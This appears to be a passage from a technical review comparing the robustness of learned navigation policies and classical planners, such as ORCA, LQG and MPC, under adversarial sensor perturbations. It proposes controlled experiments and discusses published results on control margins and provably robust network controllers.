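None of the published comparisons reviewed here attacks the sensors of both a learned policy and a tuned classical planner with a search designed for each. Dinashi used strong gradient attacks in closed loop, but both targets were networks. Wong and colleagues showed that hand-written rules can stop a misled network from steering a car off course, but did not include a separate classical planner for comparison. The flight benchmarks and Look's comparison of sixteen planners include good classical baselines but no attacks.

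The obstacle-position study would be the easiest to turn into the missing comparison, because its planners already share an input. The tester would replace the random errors with errors of limited size, chosen first by the same black-box search for every planner and then by an attack tailored to each. The attack would have to change positions and velocities together, so that a planner couldn't undo it with simple arithmetic. The tester would also need to tune ORCA's safety radius as carefully as the networks' training, and report collisions separately from timeouts.

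The computation required should be modest. The team ran 12,000 test cases with up to ten obstacles in each condition. Searching 100 possible attacks in each of 1,200 scenes would take 120,000 runs per planner, or ten times as many. That would be enough to learn whether the large gap between ORCA and the networks remains when an attacker chooses the errors.

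## Testing whether learning causes the difference

Suppose someone runs the missing comparison, searching equally hard for attacks on ORCA and on the networks, and still finds a large gap. The result would show that these networks cope better than this planner, but not that learning is the reason, because a network and a planner usually differ in several other ways.

In the illustrative example, the policy fails in 60 of the 200 scenes under the full attack and the planner fails in 44. Learning may explain the gap of 16 scenes, but at least five other differences may also explain it. A tester can examine each one by changing only that.

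| Rival cause | Difference in the illustrative example | Experiment that changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Input type | The network receives scans, the planner a costmap | Train one network on scans and an otherwise identical one on costmaps |
| Memory and filtering | The network uses one scan, while the costmap combines many | Put the same filter in front of both, or give the network ten past scans instead of one |
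| Objective | The network maximizes a training reward, the planner a weighted score | Train two identical networks, one on the usual reward and one on the planner's score |
| Sensitivity of output to input | A small change in a reading may move one system's command further | Train the same network with and without a cap on how fast its output can change |
| Training distribution | The network depends on the scenes it trained on | Retrain the same network on different scenes |

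If the costmap network fails in 46 scenes, most of the gap comes from the input type. If it still fails in about 60, the input type is not the cause. The costmap has to come from the current scan alone, because one built from many scans would change the memory as well as the input type. Wu and colleagues also found hints in their steering study that input matters.

The separate effects may not add up to the whole gap, because two changes can prevent some of the same failures. For example, switching to costmaps might prevent 14 failures and adding a filter might prevent 12, even though the gap is only 16.

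Sensitivity needs a definition. A controller π has a sensitivity limit L if, for every pair of readings o and o′,

|π(o) − π(o′)| ≤ L · (largest difference between o and o′ on any beam)

If L is 0.5 radians per second per metre, an attacker who changes each distance by up to 0.1 m can change the turning rate by at most 0.05 radians per second in any step. If capping L reduces the network's failures to the planner's level, high sensitivity probably caused the gap. But a dynamic-window planner has no finite L, since its command can jump from left to right when one distance changes by a millimetre, so low sensitivity can't explain why it is robust.

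### The same objective with and without learning

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a classical method from control theory, separates the objective from learning unusually well. It applies to a machine with a linear model and normally distributed noise. A filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and fixed gains turn the estimate into a command. For the given model, this method minimizes an average penalty that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort.

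Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, considered how far the real machine can differ from the model before an LQG system becomes unstable. The abstract gives the guaranteed margins in three words: "There are none." Doyle's example is an unstable machine with two state variables. Let m be the real effect of a command divided by the effect the model predicts, so that m = 1 is a perfect model. Stability requires both

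d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

Here d is the filter's gain, which grows with the assumed disturbance, and f is the controller's gain, which grows as errors become more costly relative to effort. Solving for m gives

1 − (d + f − 4) / (2df) < m < 1 + 1 / (df)

When d and f are both 34, m must lie between about 0.972 and 1.0009. Larger gains can make this range arbitrarily narrow.

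This fragility extends to the sensor. With one sensor and one actuator, stability depends on the product of the gains around the loop, so multiplying every reading by m has the same effect as multiplying every command by m. An attacker who made each reading 0.1% too large would destabilize this optimal classical controller.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a learning method to a version of Doyle's example. The policy had four adjustable parameters and an internal memory, and its reward was the negative of the LQG cost. The search started from 30,000 random settings and improved each one in 100 steps.

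| Controller | Average cost | Values of m it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| LQG, calculated from the model | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 |
| Policy found by search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |

The learned policy is slightly less fragile, probably because the search stopped short of the optimum. Both controllers fail if m rises by 2%, so their shared weakness comes from the objective and the incomplete measurements and doesn't require learning. The test idealizes learning, since the program computed exact gradients instead of estimating them from trial runs, and the policy is far simpler than a neural network.

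Venkataraman and Seiler then changed only the training conditions. They multiplied the policy's commands by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b up to 0.4. As b increased, the policy's margins grew but its average performance worsened. Harder training can also shrink the margins, as it does in Doyle's example when the random disturbance pushing the machine increases. Changing only the objective also affects the margins, which widen as the penalty on errors falls.

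In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the LQG controller tolerated gain errors of less than 1%. Across 25 training runs without random factors, the learned policies' tolerances ranged from about 1% to 31%. Someone who tested only one of these policies could have concluded that learning makes no difference or that it helps a great deal, depending on the policy.

A longer memory doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower limit on how much worse a linear controller learned from recorded data performs than the optimal one. The limit applies to any learning method, including those that give the controller a history of past readings. It depends on how much the data reveals about the machine and how quickly performance worsens when the estimated model is slightly wrong, and it can be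 very high for fragile problems such as variants of Doyle's. Lee and colleagues also cite work showing that no controller can make some machines robust. If a planner and a network both fail on one robot, the tester should repeat the comparison on another before blaming either method.

### A network trained to copy the planner

Training a network to copy the planner keeps the input, the memory and the intended behaviour the same. The tester records everything the planner receives, c, and the command it chooses, u(c), then fits a network π that minimizes the average of

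‖π(c) − u(c)‖²

Squared error is a poor training loss wherever the planner's command changes abruptly. With an obstacle straight ahead, the planner may turn left at 0.5 radians per second for some costmaps and right at the same rate for nearly identical ones. A network that can't tell these maps apart minimizes its error by predicting the average command, which drives the robot straight into the obstacle. Training the network to pick one of the planner's 800 arcs avoids this averaging.

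Some planners are easier to copy. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to calculate the best sequence of future commands, carries out the first and then recalculates. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits on the commands, its command is a piecewise linear function of the machine's state. A network of ReLU units, each of which outputs the larger of its input and zero, is also piecewise linear, so it suits the task. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, note that the copying error has been hard to bound, and they compute a limit that holds for every state x in a chosen range:

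‖u_network(x) − u_MPC(x)‖² ≤ γ_x ‖x‖² + γ

Such a limit is more useful here than an average error, because an attacker looks for the inputs where the copy is worst.

Before any attack, the tester should check that the copy performs like the planner. In the illustrative example the planner fails in 32 scenes without an attack, so a copy that fails in 60 is a bad copy and can't settle anything. If the clean results match, the results under a newly designed attack could mean the following:

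| Copy's failures under attack (illustrative) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 44, like the planner | A trained network in place of the calculation makes no difference, so the original gap comes from input, memory, objective or training scenes |
| About 60, like the original policy | Copying errors that an attacker can exploit are enough to produce a gap of this size |
| About 36 | The network smooths out jumps that the attack exploited in the planner |

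The middle result may instead come from the training distribution, because a copy trained only on clean costmaps has never received one with false obstacles. To check this, the tester can train a second copy on both clean and attacked costmaps, with each attacked map labelled with the planner's action on it. This copy learns the planner's mistakes as well as its successes, so the extra training isn't a defence. If its failures fall to about 44, the lack of attacked examples was the cause.

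The copy can also serve as the smooth substitute for gradient attacks on the planner. If these attacks find new failures, the planner's lead was partly due to a weak search for attacks.

### A network that only adjusts the planner

A designer can also keep the planner and let a network choose its settings. *D3DWA* (Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi, 2026) does this with a dynamic-window planner. Ten times a second, a network picks the weights for progress, clearance and speed, and decides how many seconds ahead the planner simulates each arc. Each weight can be 1, 2 or 3 and the horizon can be 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, which gives 100 distinct combinations. The planner still generates the arcs and checks them for collisions.

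| Planner settings | Simulated courses completed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Three fixed choices of weights, 4-second horizon | 2, 5 and 6 |
| Weights chosen from a learned table, 4-second horizon | 5 |
| Weights chosen by the network, 4-second horizon | 6 |
| Weights and horizon chosen by the network | 8 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the network can change the horizon, so this ability accounts for the two extra courses. Both the learning method and the description of the robot's situation changed between the learned table and the network, so Jooyandeh and colleagues don't attribute the network's gain over the table to either one alone.

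The fixed planners were tested only with a 4-second horizon, and a fixed horizon of 2 or 3 seconds might also have completed the narrow courses. On one of these courses, the network chose a 5-second horizon along a straight section and a 2-second horizon at a tight turn, which suggests that switching helped. The physical tests had one run per condition, and none of these systems was tested under attack.

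Under attack, this design allows a test that a complete learned policy doesn't. In simulation, the tester can give the network and the planner different scans:

| Test (illustrative) | Scan for the network | Scan for the planner | Failures, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | None | Attacked | 44 |
| Adjusted settings, network protected | True | Attacked | 38 |
| Adjusted settings | Attacked | Attacked | 52 |

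Here, adjusting the settings prevents 6 failures when the network receives true scans, but misleading the network adds 14. The learned component would therefore be useful when it receives true scans but do more harm than good under this attack. If the last two rows were equal, the attack would be causing failures only through the planner. If the last row were below 44, learning would help even when the attacker can mislead the network.

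The result would apply only to a network with this much influence. In *D3DWA*, the clearance weight can't fall below 1, but the network in Castellani and colleagues' microrobot could set it to 0. Widening the weight's permitted range without changing the network's design would show whether the danger comes from learning or from how much control the designer gave the network.

### The same filter in front of both

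Giving the learned policy and the planner the same filter tests whether the planner is robust only because its costmap combines many scans. The filter could, for example, take the median of the last three distances on each beam. If the attacker can falsify at most one of any three consecutive scans, no false echo gets through.

| Failures out of 200 (illustrative) | No added filter | Same filter |
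|---|---|---|
| Policy | 50 | 11 |
| Planner | 38 | 34 |

The policy is ahead of the planner again, as it was without an attack. Filtering therefore explains the planner's advantage under this attack. If both systems had improved by the same number of scenes, memory would not have been the cause. If the planner's lead had grown, the filter's delay might have been harming the network, or the filtered scans might have differed from its training data. Retraining the network on filtered scans would distinguish these explanations.

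This filter also reports obstacles late. At 0.5 m/s, the middle of three readings from a wall ahead is 0.1 m too long. That error uses up the planner's whole safety margin unless the software corrects the older readings for the robot's movement. An attacker who can falsify two scans in a row gets past the filter, so both filtered systems need a new search.

### Classical and simple controllers can be fragile too

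Doyle's example already rules out the general claim that classical control is robust. A neural network can even have a better robustness guarantee than a classical controller. In *Convex neural network synthesis for robustness in the 1-norm*, Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2024) started with an MPC that plans ten commands ahead and rewrote it exactly as a neural network, taking the weights from the MPC's model and cost function instead of training them. They then calculated a second network with nearly the same weights but a smaller upper bound on how much the output can differ between two permitted inputs. The bound was 1,751 for the MPC and 560 for the second network, which still closely reproduced the MPC's behaviour.

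The threefold difference between the bounds doesn't show which controller is actually more sensitive. The MPC keeps every command between −10 and 10, so two of its ten-command plans can differ by at most 20 per command, or 200 in total, and both bounds are above that. The second network also came from an optimization program, not from training. The example therefore shows that a network need not have a worse guarantee than the planner it imitates, but it isn't evidence about the effect of learning.

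Simple formulas are not automatically safer either. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) compared deep networks with short formulas and very small networks. In one task, where the controller must swing a pendulum up and balance it, they kept each controller the same and changed the numerical method the simulator uses to calculate the pendulum's motion. A perfect score on this task is 0.

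| Pendulum controller | Average score, original method | Average score, changed method |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| New formula | −165 | −659 |
| Network with 10 units | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The published formula nearly matched the deep network under the original conditions, but did far worse after a change that should hardly matter. Cyranka and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to show that, under some simulator settings, the formula can keep the pendulum repeating the same motion forever without balancing it. They warn that an adversary who knows about such motions and can reconfigure the system could steer it into one.

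They conclude that simpler controllers have more of these persistent failures. Their averages support this, but their worst cases support it less clearly. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the worst run found for the deep network at one smaller time step had a penalty of about 396,000, compared with 11,000 for the formula. The study also changed the simulator, not the sensors. The formulas came from learning methods, so the results are evidence against the idea that readable controllers are safe, but only indirect evidence against classical planners.

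### Making a network robust

Making networks more robust can make them less accurate. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that this trade-off exists when a controller relies on a learned method to estimate its state from a sensor such as a camera. Estimators that minimize the average error for the learned sensor statistics tend to do badly when those statistics change. More varied training data makes performance steadier but limits accuracy under normal conditions. Because the trade-off comes from the learned perception, it also applies to a classical planner that relies on a learned detector to find obstacles.

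Caution can also be unavoidable. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) limits how strongly perception errors may affect the vehicle's state, and describes a class of problems in which this limit is necessary. In an extreme case, when Drummond, Guiver and Turner let their program change the weights freely enough, the most robust network it found output zero for every input. Such a network is useless for control, although no sensor attack can change its command.

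Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, come closest to the two-by-two test of ordinary and hardened systems. They began with a classical robust controller and a function V(x) that measures how far the state x is from its target. A command is safe if V shrinks fast enough under every permitted disturbance:

dV/dt ≤ −αV

where α sets the required speed. If the network's command passes this test, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the nearest command that does. Donti and colleagues tried five simulated tasks, including a cart with a pole, a drone and a small power grid, and calculated a separate worst-case disturbance for each controller.

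| Design | Classical controllers: tasks in which they became unstable | Networks: tasks in which they became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear controller: 5 of 5 | Trained with a known model: 4 of 5; trained with PPO: 3 of 5 |
| Trained against an adversary | Not tested | 2 of 5 |
| Robust by proof | Linear controller: 0 of 5; MPC: 1 of 5, for numerical reasons | Trained with a known model: 0 of 5; trained with PPO: 0 of 5 |

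Ordinary versions of both kinds mostly failed, and the PPO network did badly even in the two tasks where it stayed stable. Versions with a proof nearly always stayed stable. In these tests, designing for the worst case mattered much more than whether the controller was a network. Training against an adversary was not a full substitute for a proof.

Without the worst-case disturbance, adding the guarantee raised the loss of the network trained with a known model from 16 to 69 in the first task. Both versions still did better than the robust linear controller, which had a loss of 253. A controller can also stay stable but perform poorly. Under the worst disturbance in the power-grid task, the two robust networks had losses of 7.7 and 8.9, compared with 1.0 for the robust linear controller. The robust networks also aren't purely learned, because their guarantee comes from the classical design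 they contain.

The disturbances changed how the machine moved, but every controller still received the machine's true state, so none of them was a sensor attack. Under a sensor attack, the safety test would check commands against a false state and could approve an unsafe command. Robust optimization over all the possible true states could restore the safety guarantee, as long as at least one command is safe in all of them.
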